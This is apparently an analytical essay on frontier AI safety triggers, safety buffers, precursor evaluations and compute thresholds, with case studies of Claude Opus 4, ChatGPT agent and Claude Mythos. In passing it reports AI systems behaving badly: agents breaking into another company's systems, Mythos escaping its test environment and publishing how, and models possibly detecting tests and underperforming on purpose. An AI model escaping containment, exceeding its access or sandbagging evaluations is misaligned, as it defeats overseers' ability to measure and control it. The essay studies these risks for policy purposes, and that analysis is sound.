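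He doesn't say how long such security would take to build. If it took two years and the company started only when the trigger fired, an open model with the same capability would have been available for 20 months when the work was finished, assuming a four-month lag. The new security would still protect the company's later models, but it would be too late to contain the capability that set off the trigger.

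The company could pause development for those two years, as an if-then commitment would require. That would keep its own weights from becoming the source of the capability, but it wouldn't stop the open model from arriving. Painter expects companies in this situation to invoke an escape clause. He concludes that faster progress on security would make the dilemma easier.

Legislation has the same problem. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, warned in 2024 that if governments wait until a model crosses a tripwire, "and legislation takes another 24 months from then", they may act too late. The 24-month figure was an assumption, but not an unreasonable one. California's governor signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed a broader bill, and the EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. Even the year in California is longer than the longest lag in the table above.

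Transformer proposed that governments require companies to write if-then commitments and keep them, without setting the individual tripwires in law. The slow work of passing a law would then be done before anyone needs it. Optimists may still object that such a law will be hard to repeal, but a duty to publish a plan and follow it at least leaves the details open to correction.

### Using the lag to prepare

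Some critics of strict triggers accept that dangerous capabilities will spread and ask how society should prepare. Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The first developer to reach a capability needs a lot of money and computing power, but the cost then falls until many others can reach it too. Stopping them all would require increasingly intrusive controls. She would rather treat a capability's first appearance as notice that it will soon be widely available, and use the remaining time to strengthen defences.

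While Anthropic was holding back Mythos in 2026, its partners found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model, according to Fasano and colleagues. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a spike in publicly disclosed flaws after Mythos appeared, which supports the claim that defenders used the time to find flaws.

But finding a flaw protects users only once they have installed the fix. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had published but not yet sent to users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and built attacks that could steal a visitor's passwords as soon as a web page loaded. An attack needed about $1,000 of computing power. Publishing a fix can therefore help attackers until users have it, so an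 adaptation buffer has to be long enough for the slowest users to install the fix.

In Toner's account, a late trigger does damage that continues after the capability has spread. Suppose an open model would do $10 billion of harm to an unprepared society, and each month of preparation before it arrives prevents $1 billion of that harm. If defenders start work when the trigger fires, an on-time trigger gives them four months and cuts the harm to $6 billion. A trigger that is two months late leaves it at $8 billion, plus the harm from any misuse of the closed model in the meantime. This assumes that the company tells defenders about the danger. If it quietly adds a filter, no one uses those months to prepare.

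Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They prioritise resilience, meaning society's ability to limit and recover from harm, over attempts to stop AI from spreading. Those attempts can fail if one capable developer refuses to cooperate, and in the meantime they concentrate power in a few companies. A model also often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A fraudulent email may look like any other persuasive email, so they would rely more on email filters and other protections for the people being targeted.

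Open models can contribute to resilience. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's runaway agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its own.

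If resilience works, it lowers L no matter who builds the dangerous model, and a lower L justifies a later trigger. If better defences cut both camps' losses by 80%, the pessimist's threshold would rise from 0.625% to about 3%, and the optimist's from 10% to 50%. Better defences also limit the damage when a trigger fires late or never, which no safeguard on a single model can do. But L falls only once the defences exist, so a government that relaxes a trigger because it plans to improve hospital security next year is relaxing it too early.

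### Harms that nobody can absorb

Pessimists reply that resilience suits small, separate harms, such as fraud and most hacking, where victims can recover and learn from each attack. It suits an engineered pandemic much less well, because doctors can't update people's bodies as Mozilla updates a browser, and millions might die before a vaccine was ready. If better defences removed only a tenth of the loss, the pessimist's threshold would rise only from 0.625% to 0.69%. The damage would also be permanent, so the irreversibility effect would apply.

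This is a good argument against relying on resilience alone, but triggering safeguards early on closed models doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose that once weapons advice is available without safeguards, there is a 1% chance each month that somebody uses it to start a pandemic. Over two years, the chance is about 21%. If perfect safeguards on closed models keep the advice from everyone for the first four months, until an open model provides it in the fifth, the two-year chance falls to about 18%. That reduction could save an enormous number of lives and may well justify the safeguards, but most of the risk remains.

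To reduce it much further, pessimists need either a rule that open developers also follow or defences outside AI, such as controls on DNA synthesis. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts apply strongly to the first option, because the rule would have to bind developers in several rival countries. A temporary ban could still be useful. If Z.ai had held back GLM-5.3's weights for four months instead of two weeks, the lag behind American systems would have grown from NIST's figure of four months to about seven and a half, giving defenders nearly twice as long to prepare.

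## Can precursor capabilities give enough warning?

If strong security takes two years to build, a developer that starts work only when a model becomes dangerous will finish two years late. To start earlier, the developer can watch for a precursor capability, which is an easier skill that models should gain before the dangerous one.

### What makes a good precursor

A good precursor appears before the dangerous capability by a roughly known interval, and the capability usually follows it. It is hard to find one test that meets all of these conditions. A virology quiz gives early warning, but a model can pass it and still be no help in a laboratory. A realistic laboratory trial raises fewer false alarms, so a positive result is stronger evidence of danger, but there may be little time left to respond once a model passes.

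The absence of a precursor capability can also be reassuring, if the danger really depends on that capability. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives an example from "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated server and retrieve hidden information. Google reasons that a model that does badly on these exercises can't carry out a whole attack by itself. Such a model could still speed up human attackers at stages the exercises leave out, so Google doesn't use the exercises to rule out that danger.

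A precursor is only worth watching if it leads to something serious. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, suggests five conditions for a tripwire:

- There is a plausible way for a model with the capability to harm society.
- The safeguards are hard to put in place. If they were cheap and quick, developers could simply adopt them now.
- The damage could be very high, with a real chance of more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.
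- The description is clear enough for somebody to design a test from it.
- The capability might emerge fairly soon.

For the fourth condition, Karnofsky proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. Researchers can then work backwards to tests that are easier to run, which are useful if a model would have to pass them before it could pass the limit eval. A model that passes the limit eval might still be harmless in the real world, but no better test would be left, so he thinks the developer should assume a strong possibility of danger.

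His limit eval for biological weapons tests whether a model can guide an amateur through an entire safe task as difficult as making the weapon. The single laboratory steps and written questions from his primer are easier tests that come before it. For the more advanced danger of a model helping a state's weapons programme, he points to the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American weapons laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.

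One of Karnofsky's cyber tripwires is a model that dramatically speeds up the discovery of valuable software flaws. The limit eval would give professional flaw-hunters early access to the model and measure whether they find many more flaws. Such a model is a plausible precursor to one that can run whole hacking operations, but the danger may not follow, because defenders can use the same model to find and fix the flaws first. He also thinks the case for very high damage is weaker here than for biological weapons.

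The interval between the precursor and the dangerous capability is the hardest thing to establish for either example. Nobody has observed models progress from answering biology quizzes to helping with a real attack, so the time this takes is unknown.

### How developers have built safety buffers

A safety buffer is a deliberate gap between the trigger point and the danger level. In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test for "warning signs" during training and to pause before a model's abilities outgrew its security measures. The policy also built a buffer into its definition of a dangerous model, which included any model that could gain the dangerous ability through further work costing less than 1% of its original training. For self-replication, the threshold was itself an early sign, since a model reached it by succeeding on half of a set of laboratory tasks with nobody trying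 to stop it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) required a new full assessment if a model represented a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods. It also required one once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting had built up.

The same version used a precursor for the automation of AI research. Anthropic would test whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The company aimed to have stronger security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model could do them. It would then publish an update and start testing for the automation threshold itself. Models that couldn't do the two-to-eight-hour tasks didn't need these harder tests.

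Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) relies much less on numbers set in advance. Anthropic now says it can't specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It recommends that the industry provide a strong argument that the risk is low. This approach makes sense if today's tests will soon be obsolete, but outsiders can't use it to work out how much warning to expect.

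Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below each of its critical capability levels. In the 2025 model card, Google described the gap between the two only as significant. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular tests will reach the critical level. That assumption depends on capabilities growing fairly smoothly.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (April 2026) keeps the alerts, which can now draw on expert judgement as well as test scores. The company may test more often or move the alert if progress becomes too fast for the buffer. When a model sets off an alert, staff assess how close it is to the danger level and write a response plan, which usually involves adding safeguards. But if the model still seems far from the danger level and the risks seem acceptable, the plan may be to update the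 alert threshold instead.

Some people will see changing the threshold as a sensible response to a false alarm, while others will worry that a company can change a threshold whenever it becomes inconvenient. Google DeepMind could address much of this worry by publishing the old threshold, the new one and its reasons for the change.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro alert

Gemini 2.5 Pro set off one of these alerts in 2025. The relevant danger level was the ability to cut the cost of high-impact cyberattacks to a tenth or less of what it would be with 2024 AI tools. Google had built new challenges covering four skills attackers need, from researching a target to staying hidden. The March version of the model solved 6 of the 8 easy challenges, 11 of the 28 medium ones and 4 of the 12 hard ones.

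Google decided that the model was not yet dangerous, because it failed most of the hard challenges, which are the ones that resemble real attacks. But Google thought that revisions "in the next few months" could produce a dangerous model, so it sped up its work on safeguards and planned to test more often.

In May, Google repeated some of the cyber tests on an updated version. The new version solved one fewer easy challenge, two more medium ones and the same number of hard ones, and Google again concluded that it was below the danger level. The March model hadn't triggered an alert for the other dangers, so the buffer let Google skip a good deal of testing and judge the May version unlikely to be dangerous based on the March results.

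*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) welcomes Google's openness but calls it "chilling" that Google alone chose the threshold, judged whether the model had crossed it and decided what to do. The paper calls for independent bodies to help set thresholds, with adequate margins of safety.

The danger level was further away than the "few months" Google had feared, and its models still had not reached it about a year later. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, available by March 2026, both reached the alert level but not the danger level, according to the excerpt from Google's documentation in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

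A year of warning is useful to a developer that needs time to build safeguards. But if the alert stays on for that whole year, the developer can't use it to tell a model that has just triggered it from one that is almost dangerous. A second alert, set closer to the danger level, would help distinguish them.

The results may not be fully comparable either, because Google DeepMind reworded the danger level in the meantime. Version 3.1 no longer mentions a tenfold cut in costs. A model now reaches the level if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

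### How much time does a buffer buy?

Suppose a model's ability doubles every d months, and the danger level is B times the trigger point. After T months, ability has grown by a factor of 2^(T/d). It reaches the danger level when 2^(T/d) = B, so the lead time is

T = d × log₂B.

A fourfold buffer is two doublings. If ability doubles every seven months, it gives 14 months of warning.

The best-known measure of how fast AI capabilities double uses METR's "time horizon". A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Subsequent estimates of the doubling time by AISI and Anthropic are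 close to four months.

| Doubling time | Lead time from a fourfold buffer | Buffer needed for 12 months | Buffer needed for 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 4 months | 8 months | 8 times | 64 times |
| 89 days | 6 months | 17 times | About 300 times |

A fixed buffer is a ratio between models' current ability and the dangerous level, so it gives engineers less time to build security as progress speeds up. The buffer needed to give them the same amount of time also grows very quickly. If ability doubles every four months, a developer that needs two years would have to start when models have one sixty-fourth of the dangerous level of ability. An optimist could reasonably doubt, that early, that models will ever become dangerous.

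A fourfold buffer can run out within seven months, as recent models show. METR's January figures put the time horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, 3.4 times as long. METR put Mythos Preview, evaluated in March, at 16 hours or more, which is at least 4.5 times GPT-5's figure. A developer that had planned on the older seven-month doubling time would have expected the buffer to last 14 months.

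The calculation also assumes that the developer notices as soon as a model passes the trigger point. In practice a model may pass it the day after a test. If ability can grow by a factor of J before the next test, the developer can count on only

d × log₂(B/J)

months of warning. With a fourfold buffer and a test after every fourfold increase, that is zero. An eightfold buffer would leave one doubling, or four months at a four-month doubling time.

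This exposes a weakness in Google's rule. If a model below the alert threshold today can't lead to a dangerous one before the next test, the alert will come before a model reaches the danger level. But the next model tested could already be just short of that level when it triggers the alert, which would leave almost no time to respond. The buffer has to cover the time between tests plus the time it takes to build the safeguards.

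The buffer and the doubling time must use the same units, and a fourfold increase in effective compute does not mean a fourfold increase in time horizon. Anthropic's version 3.4 gives an example in which computing power and efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months. If AI began to do much of the research and the pace of progress doubled, it would take less than four months.

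Even with the right units, the formula works only if growth is smooth and the measure tracks the danger. METR's tasks are mostly about software, so a rising time horizon is fairly weak evidence of whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory work.

### How the warning can fail

The most common failure so far is a precursor test that models pass long before they are dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 75 of 76 easy capture-the-flag exercises but only 1 of 13 hard ones. It also beat every earlier Gemini model on multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry, yet Google found it could not consistently help with the key bottlenecks in making a weapon.

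As Karnofsky predicted in 2024, a high score on such a test leaves the developer in what Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity". Harder tests can also become too easy to measure the best models. By May 2026, METR considered measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks, so it could no longer say how far past 16 hours the best models were.

A sudden jump in capability can make the trigger come too late. If a new model is more than B times as capable as the last, it passes the trigger point and the danger level in the same round of tests. The jump in hacking ability that AISI saw in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, suggests that developers can't rely on smooth growth. Google DeepMind runs extra tests when it sees an exceptional jump, which helps it notice the problem but doesn't give it extra time to prepare. After such a jump, the developer has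 to hold the model back until the safeguards are ready.

Developers can at least anticipate some jumps in capability. Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists planned increases in model size among the factors that affect when to test, along with whether the developer could reverse a release. A company about to train a much larger model should therefore not wait for its next scheduled test.

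Testers may also miss some of what a model can do, even if they give it extra tools and computing power, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind do. Better methods can appear after the test. Newman and colleagues cite a study in which a team of AI agents did 4.3 times as well as a single agent on a test of software vulnerabilities. If scores rose in proportion to dangerous ability, which they may not, that improvement would use up a fourfold buffer without anyone training a new model.

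A real incident can make people doubt an earlier rating. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked. Another view in the article was that Critical might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. People need to agree on where the danger level is before they can agree on how much of the buffer is left.

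A larger buffer can compensate for tests that miss some of a model's ability if developers know roughly how much they miss. It helps much less when a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly, because its score may then have no stable relation to its ability. Anthropic says it can't guarantee that it will always be able to show that its systems won't commit sabotage, partly because models may increasingly detect and manipulate tests.

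Developers can test whether a model has the skills it would need to hide its abilities. Google's 2025 tests included 11 challenges on whether a model understands its own situation and 5 on whether it can avoid an overseer's notice, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of each. These low scores make it less likely that the model was hiding its abilities in the other tests. However, a model good enough at hiding could fail these tests on purpose, so low scores are most convincing for models that are weak in other ways.

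### Training compute as an early sign

The earliest warning comes from the amount of computing power used in training, which a developer knows roughly before training begins. A model cannot hide this amount by underperforming on tests. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶. Newman and colleagues note that such thresholds are common in policy but have significant limitations.

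A fixed compute threshold covers some models that are no longer worth worrying about. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, which puts it above the EU's threshold. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and METR estimates its time horizon at under four minutes.

The EU's training-compute threshold also misses much better models. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text). By the usual rule of six calculations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek then turned V3 into R1, a model that reasons step by step, with comparatively little extra training. In Google's comparison table, R1 answers 71.5% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, compared with 66.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which came out three months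 later.

The gap widens as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, as in Anthropic's illustration, a model that needs 10²⁶ calculations today would need only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, so a model with the same ability would fall far below California's threshold. The training total also leaves out what users add later, such as better tools or teams of agents. A distilled model can be much more capable than its own training total suggests.

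It is therefore reasonable to use compute to decide which models to test, but compute is a poor guide to which models need expensive safeguards. If exceeding a compute threshold triggers only testing, a false alarm leads to a few weeks of unnecessary testing at most. Legislators would still have to revise the threshold regularly, or add other grounds for testing, to catch capable models trained with less compute.

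### When AI speeds up AI research

Late warning is especially harmful when the danger is AI automating AI research, because that automation would shorten the doubling time. Developers can watch for a leading indicator, which appears before progress speeds up, or a lagging one, which shows that it already has.

OpenAI's framework uses both a leading and a lagging indicator in its Critical level for self-improvement. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a model that causes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.

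*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that both triggers come too late. The first requires a model that is already better at research than the best people. For the second, if "several months" means six, OpenAI would make 30 months of progress at the 2024 rate before the trigger was met, and more if the pace kept rising. The post also criticises OpenAI for not defining a generation of improvement or saying how it would recognise a superhuman researcher. OpenAI itself decides whether the triggers have been met. Outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5 for other dangers but not for self-improvement, according to the model's safety report.

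Other companies set the bar lower or leave it vague.

| Company | Sign that AI is speeding up AI research |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Five times the 2024 pace, for several months |
| Anthropic | Twice the expected pace, observed or forecast, plausibly because of automation |
| Google DeepMind | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

A forecast can trigger Anthropic's version, so it needn't wait for months of faster progress. To avoid mistaking an unusually productive year for the effect of automation, Anthropic also requires the pace to be double the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Anthropic accepts that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

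OpenAI's framework gives a warning before the Critical level, because it already requires safeguards before release at the High level. This answers part of the criticism, but a model can speed up research inside the company without being released, so a rule about deployment does little to address that danger.

A better defence of OpenAI's fivefold threshold is that a speed-up that large is hard to mistake for noise. The critical post cites an Epoch AI estimate of how fast training methods become more efficient, with a range from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The slow end is about three times the fast end, so an apparent doubling of the pace could easily be a measurement error, while a fivefold increase probably would not be. But the threshold reduces false alarms by delaying the warning, and for a process that accelerates itself, it seems better to accept more false alarms in exchange for an earlier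 warning.

One advantage of lagging indicators over tests is that they reflect what models actually do for a company's own researchers, with all its tools. Google DeepMind can use its own records of how much AI has sped up AI research because it expects no outside group to put much more effort into automating that research than it does. A developer could check such records every month and treat a smaller speed-up as a reason to investigate, well before it could prove a fivefold one.

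The post proposes halting when METR's time horizon, as measured by an independent body, passes two months. By its estimate, this would leave roughly two years to prepare, at a doubling time of about three and a half months. That looks optimistic, because two months of full-time work is about 330 hours, or 21 times Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon, and the lead-time formula gives about 15 months for that increase.

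The proposal is clearer than OpenAI's wording, but METR can't yet measure anything close to what it requires. Somebody would first have to write suitable tasks and pay skilled people to spend two months on each to confirm how long they take. They would need to start almost immediately to have the measure ready in 15 months.

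## Have the triggers used since 2025 fired too early or too late?

AI companies have switched on safeguards often enough that outsiders can compare some of the decisions with what happened next. In two biology cases from 2025, the developer acted without knowing whether its model was dangerous. In July 2026, an unreleased model broke into another company's systems before any trigger stopped it.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

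Anthropic chose the safeguards for the successor to Claude Sonnet 3.7 before it had finished testing the new model. Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the company's threshold for weapons advice to need only the baseline protections, called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), but it had improved on some tests related to biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to release its next top model under the stricter ASL-3 standard, even if it had not yet shown that the model needed it. Anthropic wanted the protections ready before they became necessary, and it expected to need practice at running them.

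The tests of Opus 4 gave conflicting results. The table compares some of them with the thresholds Anthropic had set, both taken from the model's safety report.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning how to acquire a biological weapon | Acceptable if the model multiplies people's scores by 2.8 or less, significant extra risk at 5 or more | 2.53 |
| First long virology task | Reassuring below 50%, worrying above 80% | 83% |
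| Second long virology task | The same | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | The experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, but so was Sonnet 3.7 |
| Questions about biological weapons | Beats experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | Beat them on 17 |

In the planning test, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan, which the consultancy Deloitte graded. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Every participant still made at least one critical mistake. The ratio between the two scores was 2.53, which was below the threshold, but with groups this small it could easily have exceeded it. If the internet-only group had averaged 22%, the ratio would have been about 2.9. Anthropic concluded that the result was too close to the threshold to rule out the need for ASL-3.

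Anthropic's policy at the time required the higher standard for any model that reached the threshold, or that the company had not shown to be sufficiently far below it. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the company, described the worry as a model that could help a novice terrorist like the Oklahoma City bomber Timothy McVeigh make a far more destructive weapon. Anthropic wasn't certain that Opus 4 could do this but hadn't ruled it out, so the policy required the higher standard. Ho and Berg, writing for Epoch AI, asked how Anthropic had reached that conclusion from its tests, and whether such tests measure the real risk at all.

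The safeguards were fairly narrow. Filters screened for a limited class of information, at first only about biological weapons, and Anthropic paid outsiders to find ways round them. Vetted organisations could get exemptions. The company also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model weights. One of them limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them, so that stealing such a large file would take a long time.

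Anthropic said it might remove these protections if it found that Opus 4 didn't need them, but it didn't say in the announcement what test result would decide this. It was still making such decisions in much the same way more than a year later. In July 2026, it wrote that it would "treat" its new Claude Opus 5 as able to help with known types of chemical and biological weapon, and it applied ASL-3 protections again.

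### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

Two months after the Opus 4 decision, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user. It was the first product OpenAI rated High for biological risk, according to Fortune (2025). The rating is meant for a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do so. But its earlier models had already been "on the cusp", and it thought several small improvements could together take a model past the threshold.

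The improvement was small. On 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models. It corrected flawed laboratory instructions better than they did, but still scored below the typical scientist with a PhD. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, gave it ten very hard questions that required searching the literature. It got four right, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a version that would answer anything. They thought it would be most useful to people who already had laboratory experience, and that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

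OpenAI was right to look at the total change, because a developer that compares each model only with the one before may never find a step large enough to act on. But this approach makes the date of the trigger somewhat arbitrary. If ChatGPT agent needed safeguards, then o3 can't have been far from needing them, since it did about as well on many of the same tests, and OpenAI had released o3 without a High rating. So OpenAI may have triggered the safeguards too early, or a few months too late.

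Outsiders disagreed about how well OpenAI had handled it. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the company for acting without definitive evidence. A more critical post, *ChatGPT Agent*, complained that OpenAI hadn't said whether it had put in place the security controls that a High rating calls for. Triggering safeguards on time does little good if some of them are never put in place. OpenAI applied the same reasoning that summer when it rated the reasoning version of GPT-5 High, also without definitive evidence.

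### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on whether these were false alarms is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026). Between June and August 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. These models included Opus 4, so the trial bears directly on Anthropic's decision. The list of models includes o3 but not ChatGPT agent.

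Only 4 of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models seemed most useful for growing living cells, where 69% of their users succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. People with models also got further before they failed. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with models than without.

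Optimists can fairly cite this result as a sign that the Opus 4 alarm was false. Without filters, the best models of the day didn't turn many novices into competent virologists. Even the top of the interval, 2.62, is below the 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable, although the company set that threshold for a written exercise, so the comparison is loose. The result surprised most of the experts who had tried to predict it. In a post published by METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers says that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat.

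The trial was too small to prove it, though. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. There were so few successes that two more among the model users would have put their group ahead. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

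A null result from such a trial should change people's minds only a little. The trial would have produced a null result 64% of the time if the models had doubled the odds of success, and about 95% of the time if they had no effect, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.67. A null result should therefore lower a 10% prior probability of a doubling to 7%, and a 10% prior probability of a tripling to about 3%. By the usual approximation, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling would need around 300 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this trial had. The pooled estimate uses more of the data and is better evidence against a very large effect, but it is also consistent with a doubling.

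The trial may also have underestimated what a determined person could do. The volunteers had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to examine. Someone planning an attack might also keep trying for longer than the trial's eight weeks. In other ways, the trial was too easy, because the volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory with the materials already in stock and did the tasks separately, without having to combine them into one project.

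### Why the quick tests disagreed with the laboratory

Computer-based tests had suggested a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On one widely used virology test, leading experts averaged 22%, novices with models 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

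One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills people learn through hands-on practice. Consistent with this, both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But SecureBio and RAND later analysed the volunteers' conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave wrong advice (summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, November 2026). Hong and colleagues had seen this too, especially in the DNA assembly task, where models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials.

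The trial is decent evidence that Opus 4 was below the danger level for novices, but much weaker evidence about the models of 2026. Wrong advice was one of the obstacles, and the next model may get that advice right. If clumsiness had been the only obstacle, a better chatbot would have made little difference.

Even if Opus 4 was harmless, applying the ASL-3 protections to it could still have been the correct decision. Under the cost-loss rule, a cheap safeguard is worth having even when the probability of danger is low, and Anthropic (2026) later said that the protections had come at a reasonable cost to the company. A developer can only be judged on what it knew or could have found out in time, and Anthropic didn't have the trial's results in May 2025.

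### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic announced the third version of its safety policy in February 2026, it described biological risk as being in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. It could not make a strong case that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but its results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had come out by the time it finished.

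The virology questions with images are an example of a quick test that stopped being useful. Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts' average, and Anthropic had judged that model safe to release with baseline protections. Anthropic learned almost nothing when Opus 4 also beat the average, because a test that both safe and possibly dangerous models pass has a likelihood ratio close to one.

Slower studies can finish too late to inform a release decision, because a company usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The results of the laboratory trial came out nine months after Anthropic had to decide about Opus 4. According to METR, four new frontier models appeared while the volunteers were still working. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for over a year, although a practised team could be quicker, according to the post.

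The post proposes running a large trial about twice a year and using the results to check what the quick tests mean. Companies would keep using the quick tests for each release. This would work only for releases that a company can partly reverse, which rules out open-weight models. The post also recommends that companies build their safeguards before any trial shows a need for them, because good filters take months to develop.

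It would help to agree in advance on what result would count. The post suggests that a future trial in which AI raised novices' success by 15 percentage points would be easier to interpret, now that researchers know how novices do without AI. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* were asked about a bigger effect, and thought a fivefold improvement would go with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimates of biological risk also moved closer together after they saw the 2025 results and one another's forecasts, so even an inconclusive trial can narrow a disagreement.

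The ambiguity gives optimists and pessimists different reasons to be dissatisfied. A rule that requires safeguards whenever a developer can't rule out danger will fire as soon as the easy tests stop working, however dangerous the model is. Optimists can object that nothing will ever switch the safeguards off again, and the record since May 2025 gives some support to that complaint. For pessimists, the problem is that few people outside the company were convinced. Anthropic installed filters as a precaution and had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found that its own uncertainty made a weak case for asking them to.

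### Was Claude Mythos hype?

Developers have had firmer evidence about hacking. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too powerful for general release. An opinion piece in Mint recounts the company's reasons. Mythos had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. During testing, the model had also escaped from its closed environment and posted details of how it did so on public websites. Roughly 50 vetted organisations got access in the meantime.

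Some people suspected a publicity stunt. Anthropic was reportedly in talks to raise $30 billion at a $900 billion valuation, and the announcement made it look both powerful and responsible. The Mint piece argues that the company was probably sincere, though it benefited anyway. It reasons that a company looking for attention would have released the model widely and kept quiet about its escape from the test environment. Neither argument is very convincing, since restricting access to a model also makes people want it, and an escape sounds impressive to investors. In any case, the company's motives don't show whether it was right about the model.

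The independent evidence is more useful. AISI, which doesn't sell models, measured a jump in hacking ability, the number of disclosed flaws later spiked, and GLM-5.3 showed similar abilities. Together, these findings make it unlikely that the danger was invented. Nobody can say how much damage a general release in April would have done, because defenders might also have benefited from it.

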